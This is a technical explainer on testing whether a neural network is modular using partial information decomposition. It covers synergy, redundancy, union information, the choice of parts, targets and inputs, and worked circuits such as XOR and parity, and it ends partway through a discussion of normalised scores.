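# Testing whether a neural network is modular with synergy, redundancy and partial information decomposition

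## Modularity, mutual information and synergy: the background

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that mostly do their own work. For example, a physician can explain much about the heart without mentioning the liver. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up its incoming signals, multiplied by the connection weights, and passes on a simple function of the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs some task, usually without anyone deciding which units should do what. It is therefore less clear when a trained network can be described as a set of parts, each with its own job, and when it works as a single piece.

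Whether a network is modular matters to anyone who wants to understand it by studying its parts. According to LessWrong's *Modularity*, a reference page on a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, the more modular a system is, the better the chance of understanding its computation through high-level abstractions. If a network has no separable parts, a researcher can learn little from one group of units without accounting for all the others.

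Partial information decomposition (PID) is a candidate tool for telling the two cases apart. It splits up the information that several parts of a system carry about a target, such as the network's output. With two parts, some of this information is redundant (available from either part alone), some is unique to one part, and some is synergistic (available only from both parts together). The proposal examined here is that a modular network is one whose parts have little synergy.

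### Structural and functional modularity

Researchers use "modular" in two senses, and *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) divides existing methods into structural and functional ones accordingly. In structural methods, which use the weights, a module is a group of units with dense connections to each other and sparse connections to the rest of the network. In functional methods, which use the units' activity or the information it represents, a module is a group of units that carries out a separable part of the computation.

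The usual structural score is Q, which comes from the study of graphs (networks in the mathematical sense, made of nodes and edges). Q compares the share of connections that fall inside modules with the share one would expect if the same connections ran at random, with each unit keeping its number of connections:

```
Q = sum over modules of [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]
```

Here m is the number of connections in the whole graph, L the number inside the module, and d the number of connection ends attached to the module's units. For example, suppose six units form two triangles joined by a single connection. The graph has seven connections, three of them inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven connection ends. Each triangle therefore contributes 3/7 − 1/4, and Q is 5/14, or about 0.36. Putting all six units in one module gives Q = 0. To score a network, researchers search for the division with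 the highest Q. For a neural network, they use the sizes of the weights instead of counting connections.

That last step causes problems because a connection's weight doesn't measure how much information passes through it. Suppose two units in one part always have the same activity, and both feed a unit in another part, one with weight +5 and the other with weight −5. These are two strong connections between the parts, but their contributions cancel on every input, so they carry no information across. Biases cause a similar problem. A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its sum. In the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero whenever the sum is negative, a large negative bias can keep the output at zero on every input, yet a graph built from weights alone still includes all of the unit's connections. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights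 by ten also leaves the network's outputs exactly the same but generally changes Q.

Q can be computed from a network's activity as well as from its weights, and the two values can differ. For recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes a structural Q from the matrix of connection weights and a functional Q from the correlations between the units' activities.

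Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used a simple architecture and a set of tasks that let them control the degree of structural modularity directly. Only extreme levels of structural modularity produced functional modularity, so a network could have a seemingly strong structural division without a matching division of labour. These were small, purpose-built networks, so the exact threshold may not carry over to others, but the result shows that we cannot safely infer separate functions from sparse connections.

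One possible explanation is that signals travel beyond a single connection. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests that a structurally modular network is also functionally modular only if paths of two or more steps stay within modules too. A few connections between two modules can be enough for a signal to cross and spread throughout the second. The paper offers this as a possibility to investigate, not as an established explanation of Béna and Goodman's finding.

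If weights are an unreliable guide to modularity, we need another measure. The most useful list of requirements for one comes from CallumMcDougall (2022), a post written with Lucius Bushnaq and published on 1 July 2022. It belongs to *Selection Theorems*, a sequence on the AI Alignment Forum that grew out of an AI Safety Camp project. The post roughly defines a modular system as one with more communication within its modules than between them, and gives four requirements for any measure that would make this definition exact.

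- The score must refer to a partition, meaning a particular division of the system into modules. It makes no sense to call a system modular without saying what the modules are. The natural partition to report is then the one with the best score.
- The extremes must come out right. At one end no communication passes between modules at all. At the other, every pair of modules shares as much information as any other pair, and no division is better than the next. A single module containing everything has no communication with other modules either, so the measure needs some way to keep this empty case from winning.
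- It must apply at several scales, because a module may itself have modules inside it, as an organ has cells and a cell has proteins.
- It must track the flow of information and not the architecture. A unit that never activates should make no difference to the score, whatever its weights.

The last demand is the one that Q on weights fails most plainly, and it is also the reason for turning to information theory. (The post's own suggestion was to intervene on one module's activity and measure the response in another, which is a different approach from PID.)

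### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable Y is the average uncertainty about its value:

```
H(Y) = − Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)
```

The sum runs over the possible values y, and p(y) is the probability of each. A constant has an entropy of 0. A unit that is either on or off has an entropy of 1 bit if it is on for half of the inputs, the same as a fair coin. If it is on for nine inputs in ten, its entropy is 0.47 bits, because one could guess its state correctly most of the time.

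Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

```
I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)
```

H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in Y, on average, once X is known. Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is therefore a more general measure of dependence than correlation, which can be zero for two variables with a strong nonlinear relationship.

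Conditional mutual information asks how much A adds for someone who already knows B:

```
I(A;Y|B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|A,B)
```

By the chain rule, the information that A and B jointly carry about Y is the information B carries about Y plus what A adds once B is known: I(A,B;Y) = I(B;Y) + I(A;Y|B).

With these definitions in hand, the first idea that suggests itself is to take two parts of a network, compute the mutual information between them, and call the parts modular if I(A;B) is low. CallumMcDougall and Bushnaq have a good example of why this fails. Imagine a network that looks at pictures and outputs two numbers, how many ducks there are and how many shadows. Let it count them on two completely separate tracks, so that by any reasonable standard it is modular. If ducks cast many of the shadows in the pictures, the two counts rise and fall together, and the mutual information between the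 tracks is high. The tracks have exchanged nothing. They resemble each other because the things they measure go together in the data. (A functional Q built from correlations is open to the same objection.)

Low mutual information between parts doesn't guarantee modularity either. In the exclusive-or circuit below, the parts are independent of each other, yet neither is useful without the other. To address this, we can introduce a third variable, a target Y, and ask how the information about Y is distributed between A and B rather than how much information A and B share.

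### Partial information decomposition with two parts

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction between synergy and redundancy with two letters. In the synergy example, the first letter holds an encrypted message and the second explains how to decrypt it. A reader learns nothing about the message from either letter alone but can recover all of it from both. In the redundancy example, both letters hold the same plain text, so the second adds nothing to the first. Shannon's theory has no separate quantity for either synergy or redundancy.

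PID began with Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. They proposed to divide the information that two sources carry about a target into four amounts, none of them negative: redundancy R, the unique information of each source, and synergy S. Write U_A for what is unique to A and U_B for what is unique to B. The four amounts have to add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

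```
I(A;Y)   = R + U_A
I(B;Y)   = R + U_B
I(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B + S
```

Everything on the left can be computed from the joint probabilities of A, B and Y. On the right are four unknowns, and, as Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out, three equations cannot settle them. One needs a further definition, a redundancy measure, that fixes the value of R. After that the rest follows by subtraction, and in particular

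```
S = I(A,B;Y) − I(A;Y) − I(B;Y) + R
```

A measure that assigns one more bit of redundancy also assigns one more bit of synergy. This matters a good deal for a test that relies on S, especially because Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and report no consensus on the best.

In two circuits the choice makes no difference. The first is exclusive-or (XOR). Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 in two of the four equally likely combinations, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Knowing A alone leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, because B is still unknown, so I(A;Y) = 0. By symmetry, I(B;Y) = 0. Knowing both bits determines Y, so I(A,B;Y) = 1 bit. R cannot be larger than I(A;Y), since U_A would then be negative, so R = 0. Both unique terms are therefore also zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

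The second circuit is a duplicated bit, in which A, B and Y are all copies of one fair coin flip. Each source alone gives 1 bit about Y, and so do both together, so the formula for S becomes 1 − 1 − 1 + R. Synergy cannot be negative, so R must be at least 1, and it cannot exceed I(A;Y), which is also 1. The redundancy is therefore 1 bit, and the synergy and both unique terms are zero. Williams and Beer use both circuits to illustrate what the terms should mean, and any redundancy measure that keeps all four amounts nonnegative must give the same values for them.

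In most circuits, the three equations do not determine the decomposition. Two circuits constructed for this reference have identical left-hand sides in all three equations. In the first, A and B are independent fair bits and the target is Y = (A, B). In the second, A = (d, a) and B = (d, b), where a, b and d are independent fair bits, and the target is Y = (d, a XOR b). In both circuits, each part alone carries 1 bit about the target and the two parts together carry 2 bits.

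| Circuit | I(A;Y) | I(B;Y) | I(A,B;Y) | Redundancy | Synergy | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Duplicated bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 (intuitively) | 0 (intuitively) | 0 |
| Shared bit plus XOR | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Yet the two circuits differ greatly in how modular they are. In the first, each part has its own job, while in the second, both parts duplicate one job and the other job needs both parts together. Since the three mutual informations are the same, no formula built from them alone can tell the circuits apart, so the distinction depends on the choice of redundancy measure. Williams and Beer's original measure fails to make it, because it assigns a full bit of redundancy, and therefore a full bit of synergy, to the first circuit's two separate bits. This failure is a main reason why others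 looked for alternatives.

The final column of the table holds an older quantity. Before PID, researchers measured synergy and redundancy together with a single number, which *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) traces to McGill's interaction information of 1954 and Bell's co-information of 2003. For two sources and a target,

```
co-information = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y) − I(A,B;Y)
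```

Substituting the PID equations into the co-information cancels U_A and U_B and leaves R − S. (Interaction information, in Williams and Beer's convention, has the opposite sign, S − R.) Co-information needs no redundancy measure, but it only gives the difference between redundancy and synergy. A value of zero is compatible with no redundancy and no synergy, or with a large and equal amount of each. Williams and Beer give an example with zero co-information and half a bit of both. A positive value is no more reliable as a sign of modules, since a network that stores many duplicates could have a good deal of synergy and still have positive co-information.

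With three sources, interaction information can even take the same value for pure synergy and pure redundancy. Williams and Beer compare two such systems. In one, the target is 1 when an odd number of the three source bits are 1, so all three are needed and the information is purely synergistic. In the other, all three sources are copies of the target, so the information is purely redundant. Interaction information, extended to four variables in the standard way, is +1 bit for both.

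By the chain rule and the equations above, the conditional mutual information I(A;Y|B) equals U_A + S, so it mixes A's unique information with synergy. If A adds one bit of information to what B provides, A may be doing a separate job, which would count in favour of modularity, or A and B may work only in combination, which would count against it.

### Low synergy as a definition of modularity

The hypothesis under test is that a network is modular to the extent that its parts have low synergy about a chosen target.

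The idea is attractive because if S = 0, all the information that the parts jointly carry about the target is also available from the parts one at a time, so a researcher can find it by examining each part separately. The duck and shadow counters, which looked entangled when judged by their mutual information, may no longer be a problem, because what they have in common can go into the redundancy term and leave synergy low. The score also does reasonably well on CallumMcDougall and Bushnaq's list. It refers to a definite division into parts, it can be calculated again inside any part, and it depends on how the units behave, so silent units and cancelling weights cannot inflate it. However, one of Riedl and Rosas's principles raises a concern about the hypothesis. They argue that parts can produce synergy only if they differ in function or context, because clones and tightly synchronised parts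 have only redundant information to offer. A network made of identical copies would then have no synergy and would count as perfectly modular under the proposed definition, although it has no division of labour.

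## Choosing the parts, the target and the inputs

Before computing synergy, a researcher has to choose which groups of units to treat as parts, which variable to use as the target, and which inputs to run through the network. As Riedl and Rosas point out, the theory doesn't specify the parts or the target, so a claim about synergy holds only for the parts and target chosen. The inputs matter just as much, because a trained network usually responds the same way each time it receives the same input, so entropy can only measure uncertainty about which input it received.

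### Parts

How units are grouped into parts can determine whether a network looks modular. In a circuit constructed for this reference, four units hold independent fair bits, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂, and the target is the pair (a₁ XOR a₂, b₁ XOR b₂). The circuit does two separate jobs. If the parts are (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), each part provides one bit about the target and the two together provide two bits, so a good redundancy measure should find no synergy. If the parts are (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂), neither part alone provides any information about the target, and both bits are synergy. If each unit is its own part, the circuit again looks highly synergistic, because no single unit provides any information about the target.

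High synergy between single neurons is therefore not evidence against larger modules. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) make a similar point in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*. When a network learns two tasks with two separate groups of neurons, one group can still have more internal synergy than the other.

Proca and colleagues nevertheless used single neurons as parts, in small networks with about ten neurons per layer. This choice has the advantage that a researcher doesn't have to guess at the modules beforehand. The main objection to it is that many neurons respond to several unrelated features of the input. (Interpretability researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neuroscientists speak of mixed selectivity.)

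In another constructed example, f and g are independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Neuron 1 has activity f + g, neuron 2 has activity g, and the target is f. Neuron 2 alone carries no information about f. Neuron 1 alone carries half a bit, because its activity determines f when it is 0 or 2 but leaves f completely uncertain when it is 1, which is the case for half of the inputs. Together the neurons carry a full bit, since subtracting neuron 2's activity from neuron 1's gives f exactly. The remaining half bit is synergy under any redundancy measure that keeps the four amounts nonnegative.

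The parts can also be directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of the neurons' activities. If one part is neuron 1 minus neuron 2 and the other is neuron 2, the first part equals f and carries the whole bit. The synergy is then zero, although the network hasn't changed. A unit in the next layer could do the subtraction with weights of +1 and −1, so the half bit of synergy between the neurons reflects how they store f and is little evidence about whether the network has modules. Proca and colleagues predict, but do not test, that neurons with mixed selectivity are synergistic and that neurons with a single function hold mainly unique and redundant information.

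Using subspaces, or sets of directions, as the parts avoids this problem, but the researcher then has to choose the directions. A search for the direction that best predicts the target may find one that determines it completely. The other part then can't add any information about the target, so the synergy is zero regardless of how the network works. The neuron axes are also not entirely arbitrary, because functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately. A reasonable compromise is to choose the directions without using the target and to report the neuron-level score as well.

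In large language models, researchers have used larger, ready-made components as the parts. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) used attention heads in most of the models it studied and experts in one. An attention head gathers information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text. An expert is one of several subnetworks that a model distributes tokens among. The architecture sets the boundaries of these components, which may not match the functional boundaries.

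Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also left out the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of ordinary neurons that hold a large share of a language model's weights. This omission can hide synergy. If a head holds an encrypted message and an omitted block holds the key, comparing pairs of heads won't reveal that the head and the block work together. Riedl and Rosas recommend repeating an analysis with parts of a different size, and they cite the agreement between the results for heads and for experts as an example. However, the heads and the experts belonged to different models, so we can't tell from this agreement whether the analysis would give the same result at both sizes in a single network.

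Whole subnetworks are the natural parts to use when a researcher already has a division to test. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman built the subnetworks into the architecture and then measured how far each specialised in certain sub-tasks. In an ordinary trained network, the researcher has to propose a division first. Groups of different sizes are also hard to compare fairly. *Clustering units in neural networks* describes a preliminary attempt to define modules by how much groups of neurons differ from each other. It reports that existing measures of this difference depended heavily on the number of neurons in each group, with no obvious correction. These measures were not synergy scores, but group size could affect synergy scores too, because a part with more neurons can hold more information about a target.

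### Reducing a part to one number

A head's output is a vector, or list of numbers, and synergy between long lists is hard to estimate. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore replaced each output v with its L2 norm, which is the vector's length:

```
‖v‖ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)
```

They acknowledge that this number cannot capture all the information in a head's output. It discards the output vector's direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both have norm 5, so if a head outputs one for "yes" and the other for "no", the norm is always 5 and carries no information about the answer.

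Discarding information can raise the synergy as well as lower it, so a norm-based score is not a guaranteed lower bound on the synergy. Another example constructed for this reference shows this. Let x and k be independent fair bits, with x as the target. Part A outputs a vector that points right when x = 1 and left when x = 0. Its length is 2 when x and k differ and 1 when they are equal. Part B outputs a vector of length 2 when k = 1 and length 1 when k = 0.

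With the full vectors, A's direction reveals x, so there is no synergy. With the norms, A provides only x XOR k and B provides only k, as in the XOR circuit, so the score is one bit of synergy. So a norm-based score can be too high as well as too low. Repeating the analysis with another summary, such as the output's component along a few fixed directions, would show whether a result depends on the norm.

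### Target

A synergy score is undefined without a named target Y, because Y appears in every equation of the decomposition. Changing the target can change the score. For example, the two source bits of the XOR circuit have no synergy if the target is A instead of A XOR B. The options below are all reasonable but suit different questions.

| Target | What the score describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
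| True label | How the parts divide the information that the task requires | Includes information that the network never uses |
| Model output | How the parts divide the information behind the network's decisions | Treats errors and correct answers alike |
| One output among several | Whether one particular job needs both parts | Leaves out the other jobs |
| Next layer | How the parts divide what they pass on | Includes signals that later layers discard |
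| The parts' own future | Whether the parts' next states depend on their joint past | May have nothing to do with the task |

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used the true label as the target and single neurons as the parts, in networks that classify images. If such a network is nearly always right, its output nearly always matches the label, so it matters little which of the two is the target. But the output can also be unrelated to the label. Suppose part A holds the correct label, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the network's output copies part B, an unrelated coin flip. A has one bit of unique information and B has none if the target is the label, and the reverse is true if the target is the output. The output is usually the better target for studying how a network computes its answers.

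Many networks have several outputs, and the target can be each output separately or all of them together. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* treats them separately, comparing how strongly each group of neurons correlates with each of two output channels. Combining the outputs can hide a connection between parts that a single output would reveal, even though the combined target seems more complete.

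The separate scores also don't simply add up to the joint one. Ordinary mutual information has a chain rule for two targets, just as it does for two sources. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that PID cannot have a chain rule for targets that holds regardless of the order of the outputs without breaking an elementary requirement. One such requirement is that a source with no information about the target shares none with another source. Reporting a score for each output alongside the joint score is therefore worthwhile.

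Proca and colleagues used the whole next layer as a single target. This needs no labels and works at any depth, so a researcher can follow the decomposition through the network layer by layer. The drawback is that every signal in the next layer counts equally, including those that never reach the output.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the parts' own future as the target instead. They recorded the activity of each pair of heads while a model wrote a response, and asked what the pair's activity at one token revealed about its activity at the next. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has no single natural time step, so treating each new token as one was a choice. Comparing successive tokens doesn't directly measure how signals pass from early layers to late ones within a token. Riedl and Rosas advise stating the time step and trying at least one other. Even then, two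 heads could have high synergy about their own next activity without affecting any word the model writes.

There is some evidence that choices like these change which modules one finds. *Clustering units in neural networks* grouped the neurons of 249 trained digit classifiers by eight measures of similarity, four based on how neurons respond to inputs and four on how they affect the output or the error. The groupings usually agreed well within each set of four measures but agreed little between the two sets, even in the same layer of the same network. Untrained networks showed this split slightly more strongly, so training did not cause it. These groupings did not use PID, so we can't infer from them how much synergy scores would differ, but they are a good reason to try both an input-side target, such as a feature of the image, and an output-side target.

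### Inputs

The duck-and-shadow network shows how much the inputs matter. Simplify it so that one track, A, outputs 1 if a picture contains a duck and 0 otherwise, and the other track, B, does the same for shadows. Nothing connects the tracks. Suppose that half of the pictures contain a duck, half contain a shadow, and the two features agree (both present or both absent) in 90% of pictures. Someone who knows A can then guess B correctly nine times in ten, so

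```
I(A;B) = H(B) − H(B|A) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits
```

The two tracks have 0.53 bits of mutual information, although no information passes between them. If the target is the duck output, the shadow track (B) therefore carries 0.53 bits about it. The duck track (A) determines the target by itself, so B can add nothing, and the decomposition must consist of 0.53 bits of redundancy, 0.47 bits unique to A and no synergy. The redundancy could mislead someone into thinking that the network computes the presence of ducks twice.

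Decorrelating the inputs removes the overlap. Of 1,000 training pictures, 450 have both features, 450 have neither, 50 have only a duck and 50 have only a shadow. Keeping 50 of each kind gives a balanced set of 200 in which A carries no information about B. For the duck output, the redundancy drops to zero and the full bit becomes unique to A, as it should for two unconnected tracks. This method discards 800 pictures, although one could also generate synthetic ones.

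Balancing can change the synergy. Suppose we add an output unit that reads both tracks and turns on when exactly one of the features is present. This unit computes XOR, and its information is pure synergy, but the amount depends on how often the features differ. We calculated all the values below from the definitions for this reference.

| Inputs | Features agree | I(A;B) | Synergy about the duck output | Synergy about the XOR output |
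|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 90% | 0.53 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Balanced pictures | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only pictures where they agree | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network's weights are the same in every row. If the features always agree, the XOR output never turns on, and the connection between the tracks is invisible. On balanced inputs the connection is obvious, but pictures that made up only a tenth of the training data then count for half the score.

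A score computed on inputs from outside the training distribution does not describe the network under the conditions it was trained under. Synthetic pictures may also produce patterns of activity that never occurred in training, where the network's behaviour may be of little interest. Training inputs are therefore the sensible default, with balanced inputs as a second test. If synergy is low on both, correlations in the data are unlikely to explain the result.

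Random noise also breaks the correlation between ducks and shadows, but it is a poor substitute. If no picture contains a duck or a shadow, both tracks may output 0 every time. Every entropy is then zero, and so is the synergy, so the network seems perfectly modular only because its outputs never vary. A total information I(A,B;Y) close to zero is a sign of this failure.

Smaller changes to the inputs also matter. Ehrlich and colleagues measured how many neurons one must observe at once, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label, and got different results on training images and unseen test images. Comparisons between networks need particular care. When Proca and colleagues followed networks through a sequence of tasks, they evaluated them on every task at each stage, so that a change in synergy could not come from a change in the test inputs. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues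 used prompts covering six types of task, from grammar correction to creative thinking, but each model wrote its own responses, so the models were not processing identical text when their activity was recorded.

### What to report

Riedl and Rosas offer a list of 14 items for reporting synergy, which asks for the parts and the target, with an alternative for each. It has no separate item for the input distribution, which the duck-and-shadow network shows to be just as necessary. For the choices discussed here, a study should state:

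- what the parts are, which components it leaves out, and how it summarises each part's activity;
- what the target is, whether it combines several outputs, and the time step if the target lies in the future;
- where the inputs come from, whether the network trained on them, and how strongly their relevant features correlate;
- the total information I(A,B;Y) next to the synergy;
- whether the verdict survived a different choice of parts, target and inputs.

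## Scoring a division into parts by its synergy

The score for a division into two parts is the synergy S between them. A layer of a trained network has many units, so a researcher who doesn't already have a division in mind has to compare many candidates. This requires a definition of synergy that works for any number of parts, and a rule for deciding from all the candidates' scores whether the network is modular.

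### Union information

Union information is the information that parts give about a target when they work separately, with duplicates counted once. Gomes and Figueiredo (2024), in *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*, describe it as the information that at least one of the sources provides. For two parts, it is the sum of three of the four PID terms, and synergy is whatever remains of the total:

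```
I∪(A,B;Y) = R + U_A + U_B
S = I(A,B;Y) − I∪(A,B;Y)
```

The second line also works for three or more parts. Adding up the parts' separate mutual informations instead would count shared information more than once. If the target is a coin flip and three units each copy it, each unit carries 1 bit about the target. The sum is 3 bits, but the units together carry only 1 bit, so the "synergy" would be −2 bits. The union information is 1 bit, which gives a synergy of zero.

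The exact size of the union information depends on the redundancy measure, but some of its properties do not. Griffith and Harel (2018), in *Irreducibility is Minimum Synergy Among Parts*, build their scores on a short list of requirements and leave the measure itself open. Three of these matter here:

- The union information of a single part is its ordinary mutual information with the target.
- Adding a part never lowers the union information, and leaves it unchanged if the new part is a function of a part already included.
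- Union information never exceeds the total information that the parts jointly carry.

(The other requirements are that union information is never negative, and that reordering the parts or relabelling their values makes no difference.)

### Single units and disjoint parts

Griffith and Harel use union information to define several scores, which differ in what they count as a part. Let X stand for all n units together. Two of the scores are

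```
synergy among single units = I(X;Y) − I∪(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ;Y)
information beyond disjoint parts = I(X;Y) − max I∪(A,B;Y)
```

In the first score, every unit is its own part. In the second, A and B are two non-overlapping groups that together contain all the units, and the maximum is over all such divisions. The second score is therefore the synergy left under the most favourable division. It is the natural candidate for a modularity score because a network with two separate modules should have at least one division with no synergy.

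Only two-way divisions need checking, even if the network has more than two modules. Suppose we divide the units into S, T₁ and T₂, and then merge T₁ and T₂ into one part, T. T₁ and T₂ are each functions of T, so adding them to the pair S and T leaves the union information unchanged. Removing T then cannot raise it. The three-way division therefore never has more union information than the two-way one, and the same argument works for any number of parts. For n units there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 two-way divisions, which is 3 for three units and about 550 billion for forty.

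Griffith and Harel illustrate the scores with small circuits. In XorUnique, three units hold independent fair bits, and the target has two bits: the XOR of units 1 and 2, and a copy of unit 3. The total information is 2 bits. Unit 3 provides 1 bit by itself, while units 1 and 2 provide nothing separately, so the synergy among single units is 1 bit. But if units 1 and 2 form one part and unit 3 the other, each part supplies its own bit of the target and the score is 0. (This assumes a redundancy measure that recognises two separate bits as different, which Williams and Beer's original measure does not.)

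In DoubleXor, unit 2 holds two bits and the other units hold one each. One bit of the target is the XOR of unit 1 with the first bit of unit 2, and the other is the XOR of unit 3 with the second bit of unit 2. No single unit provides any information about the target, so the synergy among single units is 2 bits. Any division must separate unit 2 from at least one of its partners, which leaves at least 1 bit of synergy between the parts.

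In Parity, the target is 1 when an odd number of the three units are 1. Any two units together give no information about it, so both scores are 1 bit. The table also includes TripleXor, in which each of the three pairs of units determines a different bit of the target.

| Circuit | Total information | Synergy among single units | Information beyond disjoint parts | Beyond two parts that may overlap |
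|---|---|---|---|---|
| XorUnique | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DoubleXor | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| TripleXor | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On these circuits, the score beyond disjoint parts separates XorUnique, which does two tasks with two groups of units, from Parity, which does one task that needs every unit, as a modularity score should. The synergy among single units is 1 bit for both circuits, so it does not separate them.

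DoubleXor is harder to judge because its two jobs share a unit. If we treated the two bits of unit 2 as separate units, we could group each with its partner, and the score would drop to 0. Another option, shown in the last column, is to put unit 2 in both parts. However, Griffith and Harel prove that a best overlapping pair can always be found among those whose parts each lack just one unit. In a layer of 100 neurons, each part would contain 99, too many to count as a module.

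### Why one spare unit gives a score of zero

Griffith and Harel also imagine 100 agents, of whom 99 cooperate to specify the target while the last works separately. The information beyond disjoint parts is zero, because separating the last agent from the others loses no information about the target. Zero correctly indicates that the whole group can be divided, but it is misleading as a description of modularity, since 99 of the 100 agents may be inseparable.

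The problem is worse than this example suggests, because the last agent needn't do anything at all. The following result is derived for this reference from the three requirements listed above. Call a unit spare if the other units carry as much information about the target without it. Let A be a spare unit and B all the other units, so that I(B;Y) = I(X;Y). Then

```
I∪(A,B;Y) ≥ I∪(B;Y) = I(B;Y) = I(X;Y)
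```

The inequality holds because adding a part never lowers union information. The first equality holds because the union information of one part is its mutual information. Union information also can't exceed the total, so I∪(A,B;Y) equals I(X;Y) and the division has no synergy. The information beyond disjoint parts is therefore zero, whatever the other units do, for any redundancy measure that meets the three requirements.

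Adding one dead neuron to any network lowers its score to 0, which makes the network look perfectly divisible. For example, the Parity circuit has a score of 1 bit. If we add a fourth unit that always outputs 0, the score drops to 0, although the three original units are as inseparable as before.

A unit can be spare without being dead or a duplicate. In another circuit constructed for this reference, the target s and the keys r₁, r₂ and r₃ are independent fair bits. Unit 1 holds r₁ and r₂, unit 2 holds s XOR r₁ and r₃, and unit 3 holds s XOR r₂ and s XOR r₃. No unit alone reveals anything about s, but any two units hold an encrypted copy of s and its key. The synergy among single units is therefore 1 bit, which is all the information the units hold about s. Any one unit is spare because the other two determine s, so the information beyond disjoint parts is 0. *Shannon observables* (2025)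 calls such information robust because it survives the loss of any single source, even though no single source holds it.

Spare units are likely to be common in real networks. A layer with hundreds of real-valued neurons usually responds differently to each input in a finite set, even if we ignore any single neuron. The remaining neurons then determine the input, and therefore the label or output, so every neuron is spare on those inputs.

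Units that are nearly spare cause nearly the same problem. Separating unit k from the rest leaves at most I(X;Y) − I(B;Y) bits of synergy, where B is the rest. By the chain rule, this difference is what unit k adds once the others are known, so

```
information beyond disjoint parts ≤ I(X_k;Y | all other units), for every k
```

A neuron that adds 0.01 bits to what the others provide therefore limits the score of the whole layer to 0.01 bits. (This also follows from a general upper bound on synergy given by Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*.)

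A high score is therefore much stronger evidence than a low one. A score of 0.8 bits means that every possible division leaves at least 0.8 bits of synergy, which is strong evidence against modules for the chosen target. A score of zero may mean that the network has two cleanly separated modules, or only that one of its neurons is unnecessary.

One repair is to remove spare units and score what remains. This works for Parity with a dead unit, whose score returns to 1 bit. But the result can depend on which unit is removed first. Suppose three units hold s, r and s XOR r, where s is the target and r is an unrelated fair bit. Each unit is spare while the other two are present. Removing s leaves an XOR circuit with 1 bit of synergy, while removing s XOR r leaves s and r, which have none. Neither pair is more faithful to the original circuit, so pruning needs either a rule for choosing between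 them or a report of the full range of results.

### Balanced and normalised divisions

Another way to stop single units from deciding the score is to consider only balanced divisions, such as those with half of the units on each side. A dead neuron is then grouped with other units in one half and doesn't distort the score.

Real modules needn't be the same size, though. For example, a circuit might have four independent fair bits a, b, c and d as inputs and the pair (a XOR b XOR c, d) as its target. The circuit computes two separate functions, and the division into {a, b, c} and {d} has no synergy under any measure that distinguishes the two target bits. Every division into two pairs splits {a, b, c} and leaves 1 bit of synergy. A balanced score would therefore count a perfectly modular circuit as partly inseparable.

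Balancing the parts does not help either if a network has enough spare capacity, because the derivation above also holds when A contains many units. If half of a layer is enough to recover all the information the layer carries about the target, splitting the layer into that half and the rest gives a score of zero.

Normalisation is a softer remedy that allows every division but divides each score by a number reflecting the size of the parts. It has a long history in integrated information theory, a theory that links consciousness to how much information a system has beyond its separate parts. Griffith (2014), in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure*, describes how the theory's older measure, φ, used it. For a division into m parts, researchers divided the information lost by

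```
(m − 1) × (entropy of the part with the least entropy)
```

They picked the division with the lowest normalised loss, then reported its loss without the normalisation. Suppose that eight units hold independent fair bits, and that separating one unit loses 0.5 bits while cutting the system in half loses 1 bit. Separating one unit has the lower loss before normalisation. After normalisation, it scores 0.5/1 = 0.5 and cutting the system in half scores 1/4 = 0.25, so the cut in half is picked.

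This formula doesn't solve the problem of spare units. A dead unit has no entropy, so the formula gives 0/0, which one could ignore. But an active neuron that responds only to something irrelevant has positive entropy and no synergy with the rest, so the formula gives zero.

A different normaliser comes closer. Griffith's 2026 paper suggests dividing by an upper bound on the synergy. For two parts, his bound for ordinary mutual information is the smaller of I(A;Y|B) and I(B;Y|A). As these equal U_A + S and U_B + S, the normalised score becomes

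```
S / (S + smaller of U_A and U_B)
```

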